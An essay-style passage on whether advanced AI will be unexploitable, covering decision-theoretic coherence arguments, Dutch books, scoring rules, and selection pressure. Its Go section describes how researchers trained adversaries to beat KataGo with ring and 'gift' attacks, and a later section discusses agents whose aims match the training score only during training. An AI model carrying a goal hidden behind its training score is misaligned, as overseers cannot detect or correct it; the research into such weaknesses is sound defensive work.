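The theorem starts with a loss function *L*(θ, *a*), which gives the loss from taking action *a* when the true state is θ. A decision rule δ chooses actions in response to observations, perhaps with the help of a coin, and its risk *R*(θ, δ) is its average loss in state θ. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A Bayes rule is one that minimises

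Σ π(θ) *R*(θ, δ)

for some set of prior probabilities π(θ). Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state. In *Complete Class*, a forum post, Abram Demski explains a sharper version for finite problems, in which a rule is admissible exactly when it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The proof uses the same separating line as before. The weights, rescaled to add up to one, are the probabilities.

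The theorem therefore derives something like beliefs from undominated choice, but only once someone has supplied the losses. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays £10 if it rains, a bet that pays £10 if it stays dry, or a safe £4. If the agent values every pound equally, the safe £4 is dominated, because tossing a coin to choose between the bets is worth £5 on average whatever the weather. If the agent instead values money at the square root of the amount, the £4 is worth 2 and the coin toss only about 1.6 on average. Taking the £4 is then the best choice for any agent that puts the chance of rain between about 37% and 63%. An observer who doesn't know how the agent values money can't tell whether its choice was dominated or what beliefs it implies.

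Demski tries to assume less. He builds his loss function from the agent's ranking of outcomes within each state, by treating coin tosses as part of the world and requiring that the agent never pass up an improvement. We then don't have to start with numbers, but we still have to know what the agent prefers in each state.

The list of states matters as much as the list of goods did. For the robot that only twitches, twitching is admissible if one possible state contains an eccentric who pays a fortune for exactly those twitches and nothing else, because every other rule does worse in that state. With enough strange states, every rule is admissible, so beliefs can be fitted to any behavior just as a score could.

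Demski also shows that the same mathematics applies if we replace states with people. A collective decision is undominated when nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and it maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. We can also replace states with candidate scores. An observer who thinks that an agent wants money, time or energy, but doesn't know which, can score each option on all three. If some alternative was better on all three, the agent made a mistake whichever of them it wanted. Otherwise, the observer learns only that the choice may have been good.

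### Dutch books

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and 70% confident that it will land tails. Yudkowsky offers the agent 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in return for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 apples.

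A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If an agent always bets in line with its credences, or degrees of belief, someone can make a Dutch book against it exactly when those credences break the laws of probability. Credences that obey the laws are called coherent.

Trading a whole apple for part of one is a loss by any score that counts more apple as better. But whether the agent would accept the trade depends on how it turns credences into choices. If four fifths of an apple were only half as good to it as a whole one, it would value the offer at 0.65 apples and refuse. It would also refuse if it valued keeping its own apple the same way it values the offer, at 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 apples. So strange credences alone don't show that an agent is exploitable.

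### Accuracy as the score

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce proposed judging credences by how close they are to the truth, which removes bets and money from the argument. We count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalise each credence for its distance from that number. A scoring rule determines the size of the penalty.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and an agent has the same credence in each. The table gives its total penalty, which is the same whichever of the three happens.

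| Credence in each possibility | Absolute error | Squared error | Cubed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.370 |
| 0.414 | 1.414 | 0.686 | 0.343 |

Only the middle row is coherent, since the three credences have to add up to one. Under squared error, it scores better than both other rows. But under absolute error, an agent with credences of 1/3 would be certain to do better by setting all three to zero, although it knows that one of the possibilities will happen. Under cubed error, it would do better with credences that add up to 1.24.

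The philosopher John Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, works out what happens for other powers of the error. With *r* possibilities and a power *n* above 1, the best equal credence is

1 / [1 + (*r* − 1)^(1/(*n* − 1))].

With more than two possibilities, the best credence in each is 1/*r* only when the power *n* is exactly 2. Even a power of 1.99 or 2.01 makes slightly incoherent credences the best. With 28 possibilities and a power of 4, the best credence in each is 1/4, so the credences add up to 7 rather than 1. Norton concludes that the argument for coherence depends almost entirely on the choice of scoring rule and very little on the idea of accuracy.

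### Strictly proper scoring rules

Most defenders of the accuracy argument restrict the class to strictly proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, someone whose credence in an event is *p* expects the lowest penalty only from announcing *p*. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who is 60% confident of an event. Under squared error, which is strictly proper, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24 from announcing 60% and 0.2425 from announcing 65%. Under absolute error, which is not strictly proper, announcing 65% instead of 60% lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

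Suppose the scoring rule is continuous and strictly proper, and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events. Predd and colleagues then prove the following for any finite list of events.

- If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower penalty however things turn out.
- If a set of credences is coherent, every other set has a higher penalty in at least one case.

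Under squared error, the proof is easy to picture on a graph. The agent with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails is at the point (0.6, 0.7), and the coherent credences lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The nearest point on the line is (0.45, 0.55). Moving there brings the agent closer to both ends of the line, and so closer to the truth whichever way the coin lands. Its penalty falls from 0.65 to 0.605 if the coin lands heads, and from 0.45 to 0.405 if it lands tails. For other strictly proper rules, the proof replaces ordinary distance with a measure suited to the rule.

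This verdict holds across a large class of scoring rules, since an observer can know that incoherent credences are dominated without knowing which strictly proper rule is the right one. Later work has enlarged the class. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extends the theorem to rules whose total penalty is not a sum. *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) credits Nielsen with another correct proof, after an earlier one by Richard Pettigrew turned out to be flawed, and notes that these proofs still assume continuity.

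### Does propriety assume the conclusion?

Joyce's 1998 argument started from several conditions that a measure of accuracy should meet, including a kind of symmetry, rather than from propriety. Together, these conditions excluded absolute error. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that absolute error is also a natural measure, and that Joyce had given no good independent reason to exclude it. Alan Hájek added in 2008 that showing every incoherent set of credences is dominated gives nobody a reason to become coherent if coherent credences might be dominated too.

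Joyce's revised argument of 2009 closed this gap by assuming that no reasonable measure makes a coherent set of credences worse than some rival in every case. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew replied in 2010 that this gives probabilities a privileged status. Why should a measure have to meet this condition for every coherent set of credences, but not for any incoherent set?

The definition of strict propriety favours coherent agents in the same way. It weights the two possible penalties by *p* and 1 − *p*, which suits an agent only if its credences that an event will and won't happen sum to one. If the agent with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails weighted the penalties for its credence in heads by those numbers, it would expect to do best under squared error by announcing 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Norton observes that strictly proper rules therefore reward people with incoherent credences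 for lying about them. This does no harm when weather services use the rules, because they ask for probabilities anyway, but Norton thinks it makes the accuracy argument circular.

This is only partly true. Half of the theorem does follow almost at once from propriety. If a coherent agent expects its own credences to do better than any others, then no others can do better in every case. But the definition of propriety doesn't mention incoherent credences, and showing that they are all dominated requires the geometry and the assumption of continuity. Norton also argues that any proof's premises must be at least as strong as its conclusion. That is true of every valid proof, and most of them aren't objectionably circular. A proof is objectionably circular if someone who doubted its conclusion could have no reason to accept its premises.

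Joyce offers such a reason. For any coherent set of credences, an agent could know that the chances match them. If a fair spinner has three equal sections, a person who knows this should have a credence of 1/3 in each. A measure seems to be a bad one if it guarantees that this person is less accurate than someone with no confidence in any section. One can accept this about spinners and dice and still doubt that all credences should be probabilities.

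Norton replies that in Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival account of uncertain belief, a zero can express complete ignorance rather than certainty that something is false. But if zero means ignorance, I see little reason to judge it by its distance from 0, the number that stands for falsehood. The case for propriety seems reasonable to me only for credences that estimate truth.

### Different rules, different replacements

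In an unpublished paper, Aaron Bronfman raised a problem that remains even if we accept propriety. For a given rule, the theorem gives a better set of credences. Under another rule, the better set may be different, and there may be no single set that is better under both.

In the coin example, we can count squared errors about tails four times as heavily as squared errors about heads, because Predd and colleagues allow a different strictly proper rule for each event. The nearest coherent replacement for (0.6, 0.7) is then (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0.45, 0.55).

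| Credences in heads and tails | Equal weights: heads | Equal weights: tails | Tails × 4: heads | Tails × 4: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.650 | 0.450 | 2.120 | 0.720 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 | 1.513 | 1.013 |
| 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.259 | 2.048 | 0.648 |

Each replacement is certain to score better under its own rule but might score worse under the other. No credences, coherent or not, are certain to score better under both. An agent that didn't know which rule mattered would know that its credences were faulty under either rule, but wouldn't know which replacement was certain to improve them.

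The fruit trader isn't in this position, because refusing the first swap fixes the problem under every score that counts its trades as a loss. Bronfman's objection also doesn't work against an agent with a single scoring rule of its own. But an outside observer would then need to know that rule to say which credences the agent should have had.

### Exploitable in one problem, better off overall?

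Pettigrew came to doubt the Dutch book argument for a different reason. In *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument*, a 2018 blog post, he agrees that it is irrational to choose a series of bets when another series is certain to do better. But he denies that credences must be irrational if they would lead to such a choice in one situation. The same credences might do very well in every other situation, and the agent might never meet anyone who offers the damaging bets. To show that the credences are faulty, we need to find others that would serve the agent better across the decisions it is likely to face.

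Pettigrew therefore measures a credence by the choices it leads to. Let *P* be a probability distribution over the decision problems that the agent might face about a proposition *X*, and let *D*ᵖ be the option that an agent with credence *p* would choose from problem *D*. The value of having credence *p* is

*g*(1, *p*) = ∫ *u*(*D*ᵖ, *X*) d*P* if *X* is true, and

*g*(0, *p*) = ∫ *u*(*D*ᵖ, not *X*) d*P* if *X* is false,

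where *u* is the utility of the chosen option. This is the average utility of the agent's choices, so higher numbers are better.

Suppose an agent that cares only about money is offered a bet that pays £1 if *X* is true, at a price drawn at random between £0 and £1. It buys whenever the price is below its credence *p*. Its average gain is *p* − *p*²/2 if *X* is true and −*p*²/2 if *X* is false. These equal ½ − ½(1 − *p*)² and −½*p*², which are squared error with the sign reversed, apart from a factor of one half and a constant. So squared error, which looked arbitrary, measures how much money a credence earns when all prices are equally likely.

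Now suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 receives one such offer on heads and another on tails. If the prices are 55p and 65p, it buys both bets for £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. At some other prices it makes a profit, and on average it gains 17.5p if the coin lands heads and 27.5p if it lands tails. With credences of 0.45 and 0.55, it would gain 19.75p and 29.75p. The agent therefore gains 2.25p less on average with the incoherent credences, whichever way the coin lands. This is a stronger criticism of them than the 20p loss at one unlucky pair of prices.

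Pettigrew proves that *g* is strictly proper if, for any two credences, the agent has some chance of facing a problem in which they lead to different choices. The theorem of Predd and colleagues then shows that any incoherent credences have coherent alternatives with a higher average utility however the world turns out. This partly answers the charge that propriety is arbitrary, since here it follows from how useful credences are for making decisions. The result also gives a meaning to the different weights in Bronfman's problem. An agent that receives four times as many offers on tails as on heads should move to 0.36 and 0.64, while one that receives equal numbers should move to 0.45 and 0.55.

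The derivation assumes that the agent chooses by expected utility, with weights of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the privilege Norton complained about remains. Pettigrew also adds up the values of the separate credences, though he hopes to do without this step. Finally, he needs the distribution *P*, which he treats as something like an objective chance. If nobody ever offered a price between 60p and 70p, credences of 0.6 and 0.7 would lead to the same choices, and the rule would no longer be strictly proper.

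Above all, he needs the utilities. He leaves open whether a similar argument could work for preferences, which would be harder because the preferences being examined are supposed to supply the score. The fruit trader could replace its cycle with any of the six strict rankings of the three fruits, and each would protect it from the pump. We can't say which ranking would serve it best over a lifetime of offers without knowing how much each fruit is worth to it, and its circular preferences don't settle that.

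## Does the way an agent was made show that it cannot be exploited?

An observer who can't tell what an agent wants may still know how people built it. If they trained it hard and discarded its weaker rivals, they probably removed any habit that repeatedly made it do worse. This is the usual argument for Avoidance, the premise that AGI will not be exploitable. The argument requires few assumptions about the agent's own aims, but it does require a score, because whoever trains or selects the agent sets the standard for what counts as doing worse.

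### The case for Avoidance

Yudkowsky made this case in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. The entry describes a traveller with circular preferences over three cities, who spends $150 on taxis and ends up back at the start. The traveller may notice that the money has gone, and the programmers of an AI that behaved this way would rather it spent their money on something else. A training method that rewards results would also favour staying put.

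Bales adds that several kinds of pressure would act together. People work to make systems more capable, keep only the best ones, and will probably use AI to improve AI.

Arbital's conclusion is weaker than Avoidance. An agent with limited computing power can't be perfectly consistent. For example, it might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher probability to the theorem together with a lemma, because the lemma suggests a proof. The claim is only that people won't be able to predict any large, specific inconsistency, since an advanced agent could easily find and remove any flaw simple enough for people to foresee. The entry also allows for exceptions, such as flaws that do no damage and systems that get their power from sheer amounts of computing rather than from refinement.

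### Bales's objections

Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing among three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A chair who wants X can hold a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then one between Y and X, which X wins. By changing the order of the votes, the chair could get either of the other plans. Bales infers that such cycles do little harm in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He makes a similar point about democracies, whose preferences can change with the governing party.

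He also doubts that greater intelligence makes an agent more consistent. Researchers have observed that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do. An agent that notices more differences between outcomes also has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales calls these points suggestive rather than decisive. He mainly argues that immunity to exploitation brings small benefits and has real drawbacks. An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploiters it never meets. To money-pump an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Someone who meets these conditions could usually find another way to exploit the agent. Fraudsters who lie, employers who use their economic power, and investors who know more than the people they trade with can all take advantage of an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

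The loss can also be tiny compared with what is at stake. Arbital shows this, perhaps unintentionally, with a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by ten.

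Suppose such a person has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a final round. A switch determines whether the final round pays a guaranteed $1 million or gives a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts at the guaranteed million. Before the draw, the person pays a cent to move the switch to the gamble. If they reach the final round, they pay another cent to move it back. They lose one cent if they miss the final round and two cents if they reach it, and they could have had the same prizes without paying anything by leaving the switch alone.

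The average loss is 1.1 cents, in a lottery worth $100,000 on average. If developers trained a system to maximise its winnings, removing this flaw would make almost no difference to its results. A trader who discovered the flaw could charge more and repeat the offer, but then the pressure to remove it depends on whether such a trader exists.

Making an agent immune to exploitation takes effort that developers could spend on something more useful, such as improving its financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes an enormous amount of computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. A hundred yes-or-no facts already give 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. An agent can reduce the computation by grouping states together, but it then ignores differences that may matter.

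The last drawback applies to an AGI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor without this cycle. The successor must lack at least one of those preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the AGI will see as paying for something worse. Bales notes that this drawback arises only if the AGI cares about the outcomes, whoever brings them about.

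These objections defeat the claim that AGI will be completely immune to exploitation. They don't rule out that the risk of exploitation will push AGI closer to being unexploitable, mainly in situations it is likely to face and especially where exploitation is a serious danger. Bales is willing to accept this weaker claim.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An incoherent agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it or choose a more coherent one, or coherent agents may beat it in competition. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the original. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a number such as twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. If she is right, an agent's incoherent preferences are a fair guide to its later ones. But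 she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and points out that people still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

According to AI Impacts, an agent could reform itself only if it could detect the flaw and change its own preferences, the likely loss was large enough to bother with, and it treated the loss as a reason to change. The fruit trader might not meet the last condition, because it could reason that each of its three swaps was an improvement and so the 3p was well spent. Its preference for an apple over the same apple less 3p supports reform, but its other preferences support making the same swaps again. Unless it trusts some of these preferences more than others, it has no clear reason to reform. Grace herself says it isn't clear that an incoherent creature should want to reform.

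An agent's makers can push it to change whether or not it minds its losses, but they may not be pushing it towards coherence. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent, but the owner still has a reason to change it. Makers push a system to do better by their own scoring function, and it becomes more coherent only as far as that function requires.

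Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, raised further doubts in 2019. Nobody can train an agent in every situation it might face, so it may behave incoherently in an unfamiliar one. Developers might also reward an agent for using little computing power, as Eric Drexler suggested for safety, and the agent would then often do better by tolerating a flaw than by using computing power to remove it. Developers might also want an incoherent agent. Peter Eckersley, for instance, proposed handling moral uncertainty by assigning each decision to a randomly chosen part of the AI, with each part representing a different moral theory.

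Wei Dai qualified all of these doubts. An agent trained in enough different situations might become an explicit maximiser and remain one in other situations. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and competition could put incoherent agents at a disadvantage. One part of Eckersley's divided AI might use its turn to rewrite the whole system in its own favour. The doubts therefore show how the pressure could fail, but not how often it will.

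### Exploitability in games

Games make it possible to test the argument from origins, because the rules supply the score. Game theorists measure a player's exploitability by how far its average score falls short against an opponent who knows its strategy and plays the best possible reply. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a strategy σ is

ε(σ) = *v* − min *u*(σ, τ)

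where *u*(σ, τ) is the player's average score against an opponent who plays τ, the minimum is over every possible τ, and *v* is the highest average score that any strategy can guarantee.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, *v* is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent always plays | Chance opponent wins | Chance opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per round |
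|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The best reply to a player who favours rock is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 1/4 of a point per round. If the player chose each move a third of the time, no opponent could gain anything on average. Unlike a money pump, always playing paper does not make the loss certain, because the player who favours rock still wins a quarter of the rounds.

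Selection removes a weakness only if some opponent takes advantage of it, so a successful strategy can still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, against opponents who always play scissors, a player who always chooses rock gains a point per round, while one who mixes the moves equally breaks even on average. A tournament that kept the highest scorers would select the player who always chooses rock, who would then lose every round to anyone who played paper.

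### Poker and Go

In some games, researchers can compute the best reply. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. They measured losses in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Their strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 big blinds per thousand hands, which is the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it. A player who always folded could lose 750 times as much.

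Luck typically changes the result of a hand by about five big blinds. Someone who played perfectly against the strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, still couldn't be confident of finishing ahead. The guarantee covers opponents nobody has met or imagined, because the calculation accounted for every possible reply. But establishing it required having the whole strategy and working out what could defeat it, not just knowing that the strategy came from extensive training.

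Go is far too large for this calculation, so researchers look for weaknesses by training an opponent against a particular program. Their best-known target is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. "Visits" measure how much it searches, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 or more per move.

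*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of games, according to the project's results page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The researchers trained the adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. Amateurs can easily beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger and lost the whole ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

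KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against these versions. They also tried their own defence, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
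|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks used variations on the ring, which look similar to people and are no harder for them to defend against. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim.

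Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's usual network with a transformer to see whether the network's design was to blame, but that version also lost to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions. If so, KataGo illustrates both Wei Dai's worry about unfamiliar situations and the lesson of the rock-paper-scissors tournament. Its training rewarded winning and little else, but no opponent it trained against took advantage of this mistake.

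The results also give some support to the weaker claim about pressure. Once KataGo trained against the original adversary, that adversary stopped being a threat, and later adversaries generally did worse when KataGo searched more. But the improvement didn't carry over reliably to new attacks, even ones that people would consider nearly identical. The ring attack is simple enough for people to learn, and KataGo remained vulnerable to it after its developer tried to remove the flaw. Yudkowsky's prediction is about advanced agents that can find and correct their own flaws, and KataGo only plays Go, so this isn't a clear counterexample.

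Later work has not settled whether a Go program can withstand new adversaries. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining transformer layers with a more conventional network design greatly reduced the success rate of a ring attacker, which had averaged 70.44%. That is encouraging, but the defences Tseng and colleagues tested also worked well against attackers they had already met. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, still presents the defeat of KataGo as an example of how vulnerable such programs are. It also describes a method of finding an agent's weaknesses that takes less computation, which searches for situations where the agent fails and doesn't involve training an opponent.

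*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start in each game. He had studied KataGo for months, and he won the last game by concentrating on territory rather than fighting. The match tested playing strength under a handicap, so it doesn't show whether a newly trained adversary could beat the 2026 version from an even start.

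### The training score and the agent's own preferences

In both games, researchers judged whether a program was exploitable without asking what it wanted. Bowling and colleagues showed that their strategy was almost unexploitable when scored in chips, and Tseng and colleagues showed that KataGo was exploitable when scored in wins. The rules fixed the score before anyone saw the programs play, so nobody could have made the verdicts circular by choosing a score to fit the programs' behaviour. The same approach works for any system whose makers publish the score they trained it on, provided that others can test the system thoroughly enough.

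But a system may not want to maximize the score it was trained on. After his match, Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. Suppose a losing player can accept a certain defeat by 5 points, or gamble on a 10% chance of winning by 1 point and a 90% chance of losing by 30. The player should gamble if only wins count, but should accept the defeat if points count, because the gamble loses 26.9 points on average. Such caution is therefore a mistake if the aim is to win, but sensible if the aim is to score points. We can count KataGo's wins to measure how well it does at winning, but not to learn whether it prefers wins or points, or has any preferences at all.

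Training can also leave an agent with an aim that matched the score only during training. Suppose developers reward a robot for gathering apples in an orchard where nothing else is red. A robot that wants red things will earn the same reward there as one that wants apples. But a trader in an autumn wood could get the robot that wants red things to swap its apples for red leaves. The robot has been cheated according to the training score, but it has made a good bargain according to its own.

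Testing an agent by its training score therefore can't show that its own preferences satisfy the axioms, which is what the forecast about AI requires. Bales's definition of preference as a disposition to choose doesn't solve this problem, because an agent's dispositions cover every choice it might face, not only those tested. The robot was already disposed to swap apples for leaves when it was in the orchard, but no test of apple-gathering there would have revealed this.

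## What may an observer infer from failing to exploit an agent?

An observer who can't learn an agent's preferences from how people built it can still try to exploit it. If every attempt fails, it may be sensible to treat the agent as a maximiser of whatever score the observer used. The LessWrong comment under *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* that called the argument from unexploitability a little circular also offered this partial reply. The commenter grants that a real AI may be a complicated and flawed process, but adds that an observer with even more flaws may have no better model of it than a simple one. A poor chess player, for instance, may have no better way to predict an above-average player's moves than to expect the player "to make high-scoring moves".

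Take a beginner rated 1100 who plays someone rated 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player whose rating is *d* points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 200 gives 0.76, close to the 75% win rate that Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, mention for such a gap, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. The stronger player still makes plenty of mistakes that a master would punish. But the beginner can't see most of them, and knows nothing about this player's habits.

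The beginner can therefore predict the result much better than the moves. If the beginner leaves a queen undefended, the opponent will probably take it. But in a quieter position, three moves may look equally sensible, and any of them could be "a high-scoring move".

The rules of chess define the score, but the beginner has to assume that the opponent is trying to maximize it. A coach who wanted the beginner to practise endgames might exchange queens early instead of looking for the quickest win. The beginner would still lose, and would have no reason to suspect that the coach had any goal other than winning.

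### Efficiency relative to an observer

The commenter's idea resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that people won't be able to foresee any large, specific inconsistency in an advanced agent. Going from this prediction to a model of the agent requires what Arbital calls a "final implicit step", which is that if we can't predict particular inconsistencies, we should reason about the agent as if it had none. According to the Arbital entry, no relevant case is known where this fails, but there could be one.

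Inferring consistency from a failure to exploit an agent is much safer for single choices than for the agent's behaviour as a whole. Imagine an agent that faces 1,000 kinds of choice and has an independent 1% chance of being inconsistent in each. An observer who doesn't know where the flaws are should predict a consistent choice every time, and will be right about 990 times. But the chance that the agent is consistent in all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The observer should therefore treat the agent as consistent when predicting any one choice, even though it is almost certainly inconsistent somewhere.

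Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't systematically predict any real error it will make. For example, a superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you couldn't predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, because it could use your reasoning to correct the estimate. For actions, efficiency means that the agent's strategy achieves at least as much expected utility, "under its own preferences", as the best strategy you can think of.

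This lets an observer rule out actions more often than predict them. The entry's example is a machine that wants only paperclips. If you can think of one plan that makes 20 paperclips and another that makes 30, you can predict that the machine won't choose the 20-paperclip plan, unless you have misjudged one of the plans. You can't predict that it will choose the 30-paperclip plan, because it may know of a plan that makes 100.

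Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. Someone watching the older engine might notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required, and could use this habit to predict its moves. The same person would find no such habit in the 2015 engine, and could explain its moves only as helping it to win. The newer engine may still have habits that a stronger player could detect. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a strange-looking move by a modern program isn't always secretly clever, but he thinks an ordinary player should assume it is.

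We already know the aims in these examples. Yudkowsky stipulates that the machine wants paperclips, and everyone knows what counts as winning at chess. If we didn't know what the machine wanted, we couldn't say which of the two plans was worse. So when we judge an agent's efficiency relative to one observer, we don't have to show that the agent is flawless, but we still have to know its preferences.

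A participant in another forum discussion said that if you can't see how to extract energy or other resources from a system, it is "inexploitable with respect to you", and therefore at least as coherent as you are. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, would likewise describe a system that you can't pump for resources as agent-like only "with respect to you", if he used the word "agent" at all.

The participant's definition, which uses resources as the score, is clear enough, but the conclusion about coherence doesn't follow. A fruit seller with consistent preferences might never discover that a customer would pay to go from apple to banana to carrot and back, while a rival with circular preferences might discover it by accident.

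People can also see a mistake without being able to profit from it. Arbital observes that a share price often rises when the company dismisses its chief executive. In such cases, many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they had no way to make money by correcting it. The company was therefore inefficient relative to those investors, even though they couldn't exploit it.

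### How much a failed search should change the odds

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is exploitable under a given scoring function. The observer runs a search that would find an exploit 90% of the time if one existed, and it finds nothing. The chance that the agent was exploitable and the search missed it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chance that there was nothing to find is 0.5. So the chance that the agent is exploitable, given the failed search, is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

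With a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability after a failed search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Starting probability | After a search that finds 90% of exploits | After one that finds 50% | After one that finds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 89% |

The detection rate depends on the score. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the agent is exploitable by its own preferences, but searches only for ways to make it lose money. If a third of the agent's possible flaws would cost it money, and the search finds 90% of those, the true detection rate is 30%. A failed search then leaves the probability that the agent is exploitable at 41%. The machine with circular preferences over the colours of its lamp won't spend energy on changing them, so a search for ways to drain its battery would detect nothing,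 and a failed search should not change the observer's opinion.

A badly chosen score also produces false alarms, such as making an agent that enjoys variety look exploitable. If 30% of unexploitable agents would look exploitable in this way, the chance that an agent is exploitable after a failed attempt rises from 9% to 12.5%. The effect on an apparent success is greater, since the chance that the agent is really exploitable falls from 100% to 75%.

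An observer's access to the agent matters as much as the scoring function. Suppose an agent may have circular preferences among three of ten fruits, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. There are 120 sets of three fruits, so an observer with time to check twelve has a 10% chance of including the right one if it exists. An observer who
 initially thought there was a 50% chance that the agent was exploitable should still think there is a 47% chance after failing. An observer who could make only two offers would never complete the circle, whichever fruits it chose. The researchers who trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo had much better access than either of these observers.

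Whether repeating the search helps depends on why it misses exploits. If it misses 10% of them by chance, a second independent failure lowers the probability that the agent is exploitable from 9% to 1%. But if 10% of exploits are of a kind the search can never find, the second failure changes nothing. One could estimate the detection rate by building test agents with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws the search finds. This works only if the real agent's flaws resemble the ones the testers thought to include.

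A blind spot matters less to an observer who will never have a better search. That observer can be nearly sure that it cannot exploit the agent, even if there is still a 9% chance that someone else could. This near-certainty is a good reason to abandon plans that rely on exploiting the agent, but not to conclude that the agent's preferences are consistent.

### The joint hypothesis problem

Financial economists have faced the same difficulty since at least 1970. Eugene Fama's efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices reflect all available information, so nobody can use that information to beat the market. But investors expect higher returns for taking more risk, so we can't say that someone has beaten the market until we know what return to expect for the risk they took. In Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, Fama says that you can't claim prices reflect the available information "unless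 you take a stance on what the price should be".

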